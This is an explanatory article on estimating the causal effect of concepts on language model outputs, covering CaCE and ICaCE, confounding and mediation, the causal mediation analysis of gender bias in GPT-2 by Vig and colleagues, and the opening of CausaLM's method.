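# Estimating the causal effect of concepts on language model outputs: CausaLM, causal mediation analysis and the CEBaB benchmark

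## What it means for a concept to affect a model's output

Concept-effect estimation measures how much a concept, meaning a human-understandable property of a text, causally affects a language model's output. Examples of concepts are the topic of a news article, the gender of a job applicant and the quality of the food in a restaurant review. A concept need not correspond to a particular word. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) note in *CausaLM* that a classifier could probably still identify the politician an article is about with the politician's name deleted.

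The work began with image classifiers, for which Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) defined the effect of a concept in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. By 2021, two of them, Amir Feder and Uri Shalit, had extended the idea to text with new co-authors in CausaLM. Some later methods change the text, some change the model's internal encoding of the text, and some trace an effect through the parts of the model. Two benchmarks provide reference effects for checking these methods' estimates. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews with one aspect of the meal changed. For *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had a language model write personal statements, medical forum posts and interviews from causal equations the researchers had specified. On the restaurant reviews, asking a language model to rewrite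 the text gave better estimates than looking up a similar existing text, but on the LIBERTy texts it gave worse ones.

In most of these studies the model is a text classifier, which takes a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. A sentiment classifier might give a restaurant review a probability of 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". Researchers want to know what it would have returned if one concept in the text had been different. Abraham and colleagues illustrate this with a toy review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. To change only the food quality, they make the lobster terrible and keep the excellent decor and the rude waiter. The difference between the classifier's outputs on the two versions is the effect of food quality on the classifier for that review.

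This differs from asking whether the model has information about food, or how food affects the stars that human diners give. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) stress in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* that a model can encode many features without using all of them in its decisions. A classifier may also react to the food more or less strongly than people do.

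### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Most of this literature uses the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its basic object is the structural causal model: a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from the variables that cause it and a random input. Suppose that a restaurant's management, *M*, influences both the food, *F*, and the service, *S*. A diner experiences both and writes a review, *X*, and a classifier *f* turns the review into a probability:

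$$F = g_F(M, U_F), \qquad S = g_S(M, U_S), \qquad X = g_X(F, S, U_X), \qquad \text{output} = f(X)$$

The *U* terms are the random inputs. *U*<sub>X</sub> stands for whatever else shapes the wording, such as the diner's vocabulary or how much time they had. Variables whose values come from outside the equations (here the *U* terms and the management) are exogenous, and those that the equations compute are endogenous. Drawing an arrow from each cause to each of its effects gives a causal graph, which cannot contain loops. Specifying how the exogenous variables are distributed as well gives a complete data-generating process for reviews.

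Anyone who has the classifier can compute *f* exactly for any text, but *g*<sub>X</sub>, the process that leads from a meal to an online review, is unknown. Goyal and colleagues made the same distinction for images. The step from image to output is known, while the step from the contents of a street to the pixels of a photograph may be very complex.

The do-operator expresses an intervention. To compute the consequences of do(*F* = good), one replaces the equation for *F* with the constant "good" and leaves every other equation unchanged. In this model, the management and the service stay the same. Selecting the reviews in which the food happened to be good is a different operation, because those reviews come disproportionately from well-managed restaurants, where the service also tends to be good.

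Management is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the concept under study and the output and so distorts a simple comparison. It affects the output through service. A mediator lies on the causal path from the concept to the output. If a good meal led diners to describe the waiter more kindly, service would be a mediator of the effect of food.

### Confounding in numbers

Let the classifier's positive score be

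$$0.2 + 0.3 \times (\text{good food}) + 0.4 \times (\text{good service})$$

where each bracket is 1 if the review describes that aspect as good and 0 if it describes it as bad. Each aspect is good in half of the reviews, and the two agree in 80% of them. Out of 100 reviews, that gives:

| Food | Service | Reviews | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 40 | 0.9 |
| good | bad | 10 | 0.5 |
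| bad | good | 10 | 0.6 |
| bad | bad | 40 | 0.2 |

The 50 reviews with good food have an average score of 0.82, and the 50 with bad food average 0.28, so comparing the averages gives an apparent food effect of 0.54. But under the formula, changing only the food moves the score by 0.3. The other 0.24 comes from service, which is good in 80% of the reviews with good food but only 20% of those with bad food, and 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24.

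The do-operator gives the correct effect of 0.3. Setting the food to good everywhere leaves good service at 50%, so the average score is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. Setting the food to bad everywhere gives an average of 0.4.

Comparing reviews with the same quality of service gives the same number without an intervention. The gap between good and bad food is 0.9 − 0.6 when service is good and 0.5 − 0.2 when it is bad, which is 0.3 in both cases. This works only if someone has thought to label service and the data contain every combination of food and service. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) call the second condition positivity in their survey, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. If food and service had been both good or both bad in every review, the plain comparison would have given 0.7, and no reweighting of those reviews could have divided it between the two.

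### CaCE and ICaCE

Goyal and colleagues called the corrected quantity the causal concept effect, or CaCE. For a concept *C* that changes from value *c* to value *c′*, it is

$$\text{CaCE}_f(C, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c)]$$

where the averages run over the texts that the data-generating process would produce under each intervention. Outside machine learning this is the average treatment effect, the quantity that a drug trial estimates, with the concept as the drug and the model's output as the patient's health.

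Since *f* returns one probability per class, CaCE is a list with one number per class. Some researchers keep the list with its signs. In CausaLM, Feder and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences. If the average probabilities for three classes move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The sum measures the size of the concept's effect but not its direction.

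An average can hide a good deal, and the person who wants an explanation often wants it for one text. Abraham and colleagues therefore defined the individual causal concept effect, ICaCE:

$$\text{ICaCE}_f(x, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c'),\, U = u] - f(x)$$

Here *x* is the actual review and *u* is the state of affairs that led to it, in this case one diner's evening at one restaurant. The formula still includes an expectation because the same evening could be described in more than one way. Given an actual pair, the review *x* and a version *x′* with the concept changed, the empirical ICaCE is *f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*).

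In the worked example, the individual effect is the same for every review because the score is a plain sum. If the score were instead 0.2 + 0.6 × (good food) × (good service), changing the food from bad to good would raise it by 0.6 in a review with good service and by zero in a review with bad service. The CaCE would average these effects to 0.3, which is not the individual effect for any review.

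For this classifier, the average effect also depends on which reviews are included. Among reviews with bad food, only 20% have good service, so changing the food to good raises their scores by 0.12 on average. Among reviews with good food, the food adds 0.48 on average. Only the mean over both groups gives the CaCE of 0.3, so the estimator of Gat and colleagues uses texts that start from either value. CaCE depends on both the model and the population of texts. If 80% of all reviews had good service, the CaCE of this classifier would be 0.48.

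### The first estimates, on images

Goyal and colleagues began their argument with a hypothetical bicycle detector. The presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in its training photographs, but the detector has learned to find bicycles without relying on cars. Removing the cars from the photographs therefore barely changes its output. An explanation method based on correlations may still identify "car" as a reason for the answer "bicycle".

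Their main example of such a method was TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, 2018). TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal activations that separates examples with the concept from examples without it, and measures how sensitive the class score is to movement in that direction. In the test, each image contained one bar. The class was the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept was its colour, red or green. Goyal and colleagues could recolour any bar and run the classifier again, which gave them the true CaCE. When both classes had equal numbers of red and green bars, the CaCE of colour and the TCAV score were both zero. They then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network still gave the same answer whatever the colour, so the CaCE stayed at zero, but the TCAV score rose to 1.0.

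The sizes of a TCAV score and a CaCE cannot be compared, because a TCAV score is not a change in probability. But a high TCAV score for a concept with no effect is still an error. TCAV also did poorly on text in the 2022 CEBaB benchmark.

Changing a concept in a natural photograph is harder, so Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short numerical code, and its decoder generates an image from a code, a class label and a concept label. In the decoder-only version of their method, they generated two images from the same random code, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the difference in the classifier's output over many codes. In the encoder-decoder version, they encoded a real image, flipped the concept label, decoded the result and compared the classifier's outputs on the new and original images.

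The table gives some of their results on data where they could also compute the true effect. Each percentage is the share of images in one of the two classes that contain the concept, which is either a red bar or an object pasted into a photograph of a bathroom or a shower. The plain comparison is the same calculation that gave 0.54 for the restaurant reviews.

| Data | True CaCE | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Plain comparison | TCAV |
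|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |

The first row shows the effect of confounding alone. If the two classes are equally common, a perfect classifier that uses only orientation would show a plain difference of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 between red and green bars, close to the measured 0.21. The second row shows that a strong enough bias in the training data does make the classifier depend on colour, though this effect is much smaller than the plain difference.

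The decoder-only estimates are close to the true effect in every case. The encoder-decoder estimates recover about half of it in the two most biased cases and almost none in the third row. This is a drawback because only the encoder-decoder version starts from a real image, so only it can explain an individual decision. It did better on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the digit, where both versions were within about 0.005 of the true effect (0.097 and 0.099 against 0.094 in the most biased set), while the plain comparison gave 0.154.

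The true effect was unknown for photographs of celebrities, so Goyal and colleagues used images from another generative network, StarGAN, as a stand-in when testing the effect of blonde hair. Their estimates were much closer to the stand-in than the plain comparison was. This is weaker evidence, since two generators could share a fault. They also warned that an autoencoder learns from the same confounded data, and may well draw a car when asked for a bicycle. As a partial safeguard, they proposed two checks: the class label itself, treated as a concept, should have a large effect, and a random dummy concept should have none. On the coloured digits, the label had an effect of 0.152, where the most one could expect was about 0.2, and the dummy concept had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check suggests a problem with the estimate, but an estimate that passes both could still be wrong.

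### The missing counterfactual text

In medicine, causal effects are hard to establish because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Language models are much easier to study, because one can run the same unchanged model on two texts and compare the outputs. Feder and colleagues note in their survey that the causal system here is the predictor itself, so its counterfactual outputs, which would be unobservable in other sciences, can be computed.

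To learn what the model would have returned had the food been bad, one needs to give the model the review that this diner would have written about the same evening with bad food, and that review does not exist. Such a text is sometimes easy to make. For example, a program can find and delete the adjectives in a news article. Changing the politician whom an article discusses is far harder, because the names, topics and adjectives in the article change with the politician. The survey's example, turning a book review into a restaurant review while leaving "everything else" the same, is harder still.

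A skilled human editor asked to turn an American text into a British one will certainly change "colors" to "colours", but may not know whether to change "congress" to "parliament". That depends on whether a text's place of origin causally affects its content. Unless the causal graph specifies this in advance, each editor will decide by intuition.

Researchers have found three ways around the gap:

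- **Write the text.** People can do it, at a price, as they did for CEBaB, and since about 2023 large language models can do it from a prompt.
- **Alter the representation.** A classifier built on a language model works from an internal encoding of the text. CausaLM trains a second copy of the language model so that its encoding no longer carries the concept, and no new text is necessary.
- **Find a similar text.** Matching, as researchers call this, searches a collection for an existing review that has the desired food quality and resembles the original in other respects.

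All three methods replace the missing quantity *f*(*x′*) with the model's output on some substitute, so the accuracy of each estimate depends on the substitute. An editor may change more than the concept, and altering an encoding may remove other information along with the concept. A matched review was written by a different diner about a different evening, so it may also differ in more than the concept.

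### Holding other concepts fixed, or letting them follow

The worked example assumed that food and service go together because of the management. Suppose instead that they go together only because diners who enjoy their meal describe the waiter more kindly. The table of 100 reviews stays the same, but service is now a mediator, so an intervention on the food also changes how diners describe the service. They describe it as good in 80% of reviews when the food is good and in 20% when the food is bad. The average score is 0.82 under do(*F* = good) and 0.28 under do(*F* = bad), so the effect of food is 0.54 after all.

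The figure of 0.3 is still correct as the direct effect, the effect of food with all other concepts held fixed. The total effect is 0.54, which lets the concepts that food influences change too. The difference of 0.24 is the indirect effect, which passes through service. (Vig and colleagues split effects in the same way over the internal components of the language model GPT-2 in their 2020 study of gender bias.) One cannot tell from the reviews alone which of the two stories is true, because that requires some knowledge of restaurants.

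Studies use the name CaCE for both direct and total effects. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can be changed while all others stay the same, though they admit this fails when concepts exclude each other. CEBaB's editors were likewise instructed to change one aspect and keep everything else constant. Toker and colleagues instead use causal equations to work out how changing one concept changes the concepts that depend on it, before the new text is written. In their equations for job applications, gender influences an applicant's quality label only through concepts such as education and work experience, so it has no effect on the label when those are held fixed. The direct effect is useful for testing whether a screening model reacts to gender itself, while the total effect measures how differently the model would treat applicants if their gender, and everything that follows from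 it, had been different.

For anyone who writes or commissions counterfactual texts, the choice between the total and the direct effect determines what to keep fixed. Gat and colleagues tell their language model to hold the confounders fixed in either case. They let the mediators vary when estimating the total effect but hold them fixed too for the direct effect.

Research on how texts affect human readers distinguishes natural effects from isolated effects. *Text-Transport* (2023) estimates the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies it. Optimistic writing nearly always expresses positive emotion too, so the natural effect of optimism includes some of the effect of that emotion. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) estimates the effect of the attribute alone, averaged over all possible variations of the rest of the text. In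 the worked example, the isolated effect of food is 0.3. The natural effect is 0.54 whether the food affects the service or the management affects both, so it equals the total effect only in the first case. The argument for natural effects is that they describe language as people use it, since optimism without any positive emotion may be hard to interpret.

Sometimes it is impossible to write a text in which the concept changes and everything else stays the same. In an appendix to CausaLM, Feder and colleagues imagine clinical notes in which a patient's depression is the only cause of the doctor's recommendation, and the note records only that recommendation. No one could remove the depression and keep the recommendation unchanged, and a note without the recommendation would be blank.

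## 2020: causal mediation analysis of gender bias in GPT-2

In the restaurant example, the effect of food could pass through another concept, the service. The parts of a network also lie between its input and its output, so researchers can study them as mediators too. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues did this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) for GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts the next word of a text. They measured how strongly GPT-2 associates professions with "he" or "she" and looked for the neurons and attention heads that carry this association to the output. A shorter account appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*.

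At the time, researchers often studied language models by training a probing classifier, a small model that predicts a property such as gender from the large model's internal values. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the large model may not use it. Testing the outputs on specially written sentences can reveal a bias but doesn't show where in the model it arises. In mediation analysis, the researcher changes an internal value and checks whether the output changes.

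### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin.

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that every patient takes aspirin if given the drug and none does otherwise. These recovery rates are invented:

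| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| **No drug** | 20% | 30% |
| **Drug** | 50% | 60% |

The total effect is the difference between treated patients, who take aspirin, and untreated patients, who don't, which is 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points. The natural direct effect is the change from giving patients the drug while keeping their aspirin at the level they would have taken without it, which is 50 − 20 = 30 points. The natural indirect effect is the change from giving patients the aspirin they would have taken with the drug, but not the drug itself, which is 30 − 20 = 10 points.

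These effects are called "natural" because each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken under one treatment or the other. Pearl contrasts them with the controlled direct effect, for which everyone takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin. There is no controlled indirect effect, because no variable can be held constant to block the direct path from drug to disease. Measuring how much of an effect passes through a particular mediator therefore requires the natural indirect effect.

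With real patients the natural version is hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

### The bias measure and the total effect

Vig and colleagues put a text edit in the place of the drug, a part of GPT-2 in the place of the aspirin, and a measure of gender bias in the place of recovery. Their simplest prompt is "The nurse said that". The stereotypical next word is "she" and the anti-stereotypical one is "he". For a prompt *u*, the bias measure is

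$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical word} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical word} \mid u)}$$

A value below 1 means the model gives the stereotypical pronoun the higher probability, and a value of 1 counts as unbiased. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, so *y* is about 0.14.

The edit, which they call set-gender, replaces the profession with a word whose gender is fixed by definition and runs against the stereotype. "Nurse" becomes "man", and "doctor" becomes "woman". After "The man said that", "he" has a probability of 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so *y* rises to about 13.1. The total effect for this prompt is the proportional change:

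$$\text{TE}(u) = \frac{y_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1 \approx \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

where "null" means that the sentence stays as it was. The average over all prompts is the total effect for the dataset. It resembles the causal concept effect, with the gender of the subject as the concept, except that it measures a proportional change.

The total effect of 92.6 reflects both the stereotype about nurses and the ordinary meaning of "man", so only part of it is bias. If GPT-2 had given "he" and "she" equal chances after "nurse", the same edit would still have raised *y* from 1 to 13.1, a total effect of 12.1, because "he" is the right pronoun for a man.

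### Changing one neuron

GPT-2 is a Transformer, a network that processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer represents every word in context as a list of numbers, and Vig and colleagues call each number a neuron. They use neurons at the profession word, so the mediator *z* might be one number in the fourth layer's representation of "nurse".

To compute the indirect effect of that neuron, they run GPT-2 on "The man said that" and record the neuron's value at the word "man". They then run it on "The nurse said that", but overwrite the same neuron at the word "nurse" with the recorded value. The later layers compute as usual. Since the prompt is still "The nurse said that", any change in the odds of "he" and "she" must have passed through the neuron. If *y* rose from 0.14 to 0.21, for instance, the neuron's indirect effect on this prompt would be 0.5.

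The direct effect reverses the roles. The prompt is now "The man said that", and the neuron keeps the value it had for "nurse". In the formulas, the second subscript gives the run from which the mediator's value comes:

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{set-gender},\, z_{\text{null}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\, z_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

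The mediator can also be a set of neurons, all overwritten at once. Later researchers call this kind of overwriting activation patching, causal tracing or an interchange intervention.

### Changing an attention head

Attention heads move information between words. For each word, a head computes weights for that word and the ones before it. The weights add up to one, and the head combines information from those words in proportion to them. GPT2-small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

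Vig and colleagues studied the attention heads using longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. The bias measure is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", where each is the geometric mean of its word probabilities. The edit changes "she" to "he".

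The mediator is the set of weights that an attention head assigns from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. For the indirect effect, the prompt keeps "she", but the head's weights are set to those from the run with "he". For the direct effect, the prompt has "he", but the head keeps its weights from the run with "she".

The total effect is easier to interpret here than it was for the nurse and the man. Both people could be of either gender, so changing the pronoun should have little effect on the continuation if the model has no stereotypes, and the total effect would be close to zero.

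### Prompts, models and total effects

To study neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates, such as "The … said that" and "The … cried because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "actress" and "monk", from the total effects. To study attention heads, they used sentences from two existing tests of pronoun resolution, taking 160 development and 130 test examples from Winobias and 44 examples from Winogender.

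They ran five sizes of GPT-2, and also a copy of the small model with random weights, which had learned nothing.

| Model | Parameters | Heads | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117M | 144 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distil | 82M | 72 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| Small | 117M | 144 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| Medium | 345M | 384 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
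| Large | 774M | 720 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| XL | 1,558M | 1,200 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

The random network shows almost no effect on the professions, so the association comes from training. On Winobias and Winogender, the effect mostly grows with model size, which Vig and colleagues attribute to larger models imitating their training text more accurately. The effect on the professions does not follow this pattern, except that it is high for the XL model.

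Vig and colleagues calculated the Winobias and Winogender averages after removing every example with a negative total effect, and then the lowest quarter of the positive ones. For GPT2-small, this left 87 of the 160 Winobias examples. Without the selection, the total effect on Winobias falls from 0.249 to 0.115 for GPT2-small and from 0.118 to 0.012 for the distilled model. The effect still grows with model size, reaching 0.660 for the XL model.

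The logarithm of GPT-2's total effect for each profession correlated moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with crowdworkers' ratings of how gendered the profession is. Vig and colleagues also report a much larger effect for stereotypically female professions than for male ones, 129.36 against 15.16 in GPT2-small, and suggest that women's professions carry stronger stereotypes. Those figures average to the overall effect of 112.28 only if about 85% of the prompts are in the "female" group, but their list has 122 stereotypically male professions and 26 female ones, not counting words gendered by definition. The labels may be swapped, or "female" may refer to the word that replaced the profession.

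### How few components match the full effect

Vig and colleagues found that, in GPT2-small, overwriting 10 heads chosen by a greedy search changes the Winobias score as much as overwriting all 144. At each step, the search adds the head that most increases the joint indirect effect. The first six heads came from layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the network. For the four smaller models, 6 to 8% of the heads were enough on Winobias and 4 to 5% on Winogender.

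One of the strongest heads, in layer 5, attends to the stereotypical person in the sentence. Another head in the same layer attends to the words just after that person, and one in layer 4 attends to the other person. An earlier visual inspection of GPT-2 had linked the first of these heads to pronoun resolution.

For the professions, overwriting 4% of the neurons in GPT2-small has the same effect as overwriting all of them. A greedy search would have taken too long with so many neurons, so Vig and colleagues ranked them by individual effect and added them in groups of 96.

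Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect when overwritten, partly cancelling the heads that increase it. Ten heads chosen because they increase the effect can therefore match the net effect of all 144, even though the remaining heads have effects of their own.

Of the selected 4% of neurons, 57% were in the word embeddings, which are the network's initial representations of the words, or in the first layer after them. The edit changes a single word, and its whole influence has to enter through that word's embedding. Replacing the entire embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" would make GPT-2 compute exactly what it computes for "The man said that". Any one-word edit should therefore have a strong effect at this point, whether or not the word relates to gender. The finding about the heads in the middle layers is more informative, because nothing in the setup forces the effect to pass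 through them.

### Do the components act independently?

Vig and colleagues compared the sum of the separate indirect effects with the effect of overwriting everything at once. For the heads on Winobias, the two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3%, so they concluded that heads work largely independently. For the neurons, the results were very different:

| | Distil | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
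|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate effects | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| All neurons at once | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

They call this synergy, meaning that neurons amplify one another's effects. However, some of the gap probably comes from the use of a ratio. Suppose that 100 neurons each independently raise *y* by 4%. Their separate effects add up to 4, but together they multiply *y* by 1.04<sup>100</sup>, or about 50, for a joint effect of about 49. Similarly, separate increases that add up to 2.1, as in the large model, could multiply *y* by at most about 8, far less than the measured 97. This difference suggests that the neurons do interact, although averages over such different prompts are not conclusive.

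Compounding makes little difference for the heads because their effects are small. If ten heads each raise *y* by 2%, their summed effect is 0.20 and their joint effect is 0.22. The two totals can also agree when interactions between heads cancel out. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) overwrote pairs of heads in three layers of GPT2-small on Winobias and found pairs whose joint effect was clearly larger or smaller than the sum of their individual effects.

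### Why direct and indirect effects need not add up

In the recovery table, the direct effect of 30 points and the indirect effect of 10 add up to the total of 40 because aspirin adds 10 points with or without the drug. Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. In a table for such patients, recovery could be 60% with both and 20% in the other three cells. The total effect is still 40 points, but the direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the indirect effect is zero because aspirin does nothing without the drug.

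Pearl's general rule for a change from *x\** to *x* involves the direct effect of the reverse change:

$$\text{TE}(x^* \to x) = \text{NIE}(x^* \to x) - \text{NDE}(x \to x^*)$$

For the patients who need both, the reverse direct effect takes away the drug but leaves the aspirin, which lowers recovery from 60% to 20%. The rule gives 0 − (−40) = 40, which is correct. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the rule becomes a plain sum. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls the part that the plain sum misses "mediated interaction".

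GPT-2 is far from linear, so Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects of its attention heads did add up approximately to the total. This held for the strongest individual heads and for all heads overwritten together. They proved that the sum is exact if, for every prompt,

$$y_{\text{edit}}(u) - y_{\text{edit},\, z_{\text{null}}(u)}(u) = y_{\text{null},\, z_{\text{edit}}(u)}(u) - y_{\text{null}}(u)$$

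The left side is the effect of changing the head's weights when the pronoun is already "he", and the right side is the effect of the same change when the pronoun is still "she". A line fitted to the two sides for every head and every Winobias example had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero. It accounted for 78% of the variation, so the condition holds well on average but less well for some heads and sentences.

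This approximate sum let the researchers divide the total effect into direct and indirect parts. In every model except the distilled one, the attention heads together accounted for more than half of the total effect. The sum is uninformative for the neurons because overwriting all of them at the changed word reproduces the edited prompt, so the indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero by definition.

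### Assumptions that the experimenter can satisfy

In medicine, a mediation estimate depends on assumptions that the data often cannot confirm. Fernainy, Godard-Sebillotte and colleagues (2025) list the main ones in *Causal mediation analysis*. The treatment must come before the mediator, and the mediator before the outcome. No unmeasured confounder may connect any two of the three. Nothing the treatment affects may confound the mediator and the outcome. The last condition would fail if the drug also disturbed patients' sleep, and poor sleep both led them to take aspirin and slowed their recovery.

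GPT-2 satisfies the first condition because it computes its layers in a fixed order. Confounding is not a problem, because the researchers choose the words and overwrite the mediator themselves.

A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer objected that the paper did not state these assumptions and that GPT-2 might violate them. The reviewer pointed to residual connections, which carry values past a layer so that they can reach the output by another route. Nearly every neuron does violate the condition about sleep, because changing "nurse" to "man" alters thousands of earlier values that influence both the neuron under study and the output. This would make an estimate based only on observing the network unreliable. But Vig and colleagues do not need such an estimate, because they can set the neuron to either value and compute each outcome directly.

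### The ratio, the prompts and the binary measure

The total effect divides by the value of *y* before the edit, so it grows without limit as that value approaches zero. If *y* is 13.1 after the edit, a starting value of 0.5 gives a total effect of about 25, and a starting value of 0.05 gives 261. A few strongly stereotyped prompts can therefore dominate an average. Vig and colleagues chose the proportional measure because the raw ratios vary so much between prompts. After "man", the odds of "he" over "she" range from 3.0 to 55.4 across the 17 templates.

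They repeated the analyses with three other measures and found the same general patterns, though sparsity was somewhat less pronounced. The size of the effects depends heavily on the measure. On Winobias, the effect is about nine times as large for the XL model as for the distilled one with the original measure, between four and five times as large with a normalised difference between the two probabilities, and less than 1.3 times as large with total variation distance.

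The prompts are short and hand-made. Another NeurIPS reviewer noted that they test the bias of a single word, while the verbs in the templates, such as "cried" and "drove", may also carry stereotypes. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that a limited set of templates cannot cover all gender bias in a language, and that their results may not hold outside English.

The measure also allows for only two genders. As a partial remedy, the researchers replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The total effects were much lower, from 7.5 to 12.5 in the four smaller models, and the neurons involved were spread over all layers. But "they" after "The accountant said that" may refer to a group of other people, so the probability includes both plural and singular uses. According to *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026),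 most work on gender bias in language models still uses two categories.

Results for other architectures were mixed. In Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text one word at a time, a few heads again dominated and the effects added up approximately. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in masked words instead, so there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words. Under six scoring schemes, the total effect of BERT-large on Winobias varied from 0.30 to 0.95, and its effects appeared sparse under one scheme but not under another. On the professions, the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa had smaller total effects than the base versions, at 1.8 against 3.7 for BERT and 1.8 against 29.6 for RoBERTa.

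### Locating an effect and measuring its size

The method shows where in the model an effect passes for a given pair of prompts, but it does not estimate how much a concept matters across the texts that people write. The average of 112.28 for GPT2-small comes from only 17 templates filled with a list of professions.

Longer texts also make the overwriting harder. "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" have the same number of words, so every internal value in one run has an obvious counterpart in the other. Two versions of a restaurant review, one with good food and one with bad, may differ in length and in dozens of words, so that it is unclear which value should replace which. Even when the values line up, the researcher must already have the second version of the text.

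## 2020 to 2021: CausaLM and counterfactual representations

Vig and colleagues wrote both versions of every prompt by hand, which works for "The nurse said that" but not for a newspaper article. Feder and colleagues raised this objection in CausaLM, released in May 2020 and published in a journal in 2021. Their method needs no second version of the text because it compares a classifier that uses the text's original encoding with one that uses an encoding without the concept.

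### Why they changed the encoding and not the text

The running example in CausaLM is a CNN commentary on a State of the Union address by Donald Trump, which calls him "petty, angry, vindictive and deceptive". If a sentiment classifier labels the article negative, the adjectives could be the reason, or the classifier may have learned to treat any article about Trump as negative. Comparing articles about Trump with other articles cannot show which explanation is right, because writers choose different adjectives for different politicians.

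Goyal and colleagues had dealt with the same problem in images by generating new ones. In 2020 this was rarely an option for text, because generators could not reliably write realistic text to a specification, let alone change one concept and nothing else. Human editors could do better, but they were too slow and expensive for a large dataset. Explaining a single decision is also harder than estimating an average effect, which only requires generating one set of texts with the concept and another without it. To explain the decision about the CNN article, a generator would have to preserve everything in the article except the concept.

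Feder and colleagues therefore left the text alone. Beside φ, the encoder that feeds the classifier *f*, they looked for a second one, φ<sub>C</sub>, with this property:

$$z(f(\phi_C(X))) = z(f(\phi_C(X')))$$

Here *z* is the list of class probabilities, and *X* and *X′* are any two texts that differ at most in the concept *C*. A useless encoder that returned the same numbers for every text would have this property too, so the second encoder must also represent all the other concepts as the original does.

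### Training the second encoder

The experiments use BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters in this version. Building a BERT classifier takes up to three stages. The developers of BERT trained the encoder on books and Wikipedia. Users can then continue this training on texts closer to their own task, which is optional. Finally, they train a small classifier on top of the encoder with labelled examples. Feder and colleagues intervene in the second stage, where they use the loss

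$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L^i_{\text{mlm}} + L^i_{\text{nsp}} + L^i_{\text{cc}} - \lambda L^i_{\text{tc}}\right)$$

The sum runs over *n* training examples. The first two terms are BERT's original objectives. In masked language modelling (*L*<sub>mlm</sub>), the model predicts hidden words from the words around them. In next sentence prediction (*L*<sub>nsp</sub>), it predicts whether one sentence followed another in the source. Keeping both helps preserve the encoder's general language ability.

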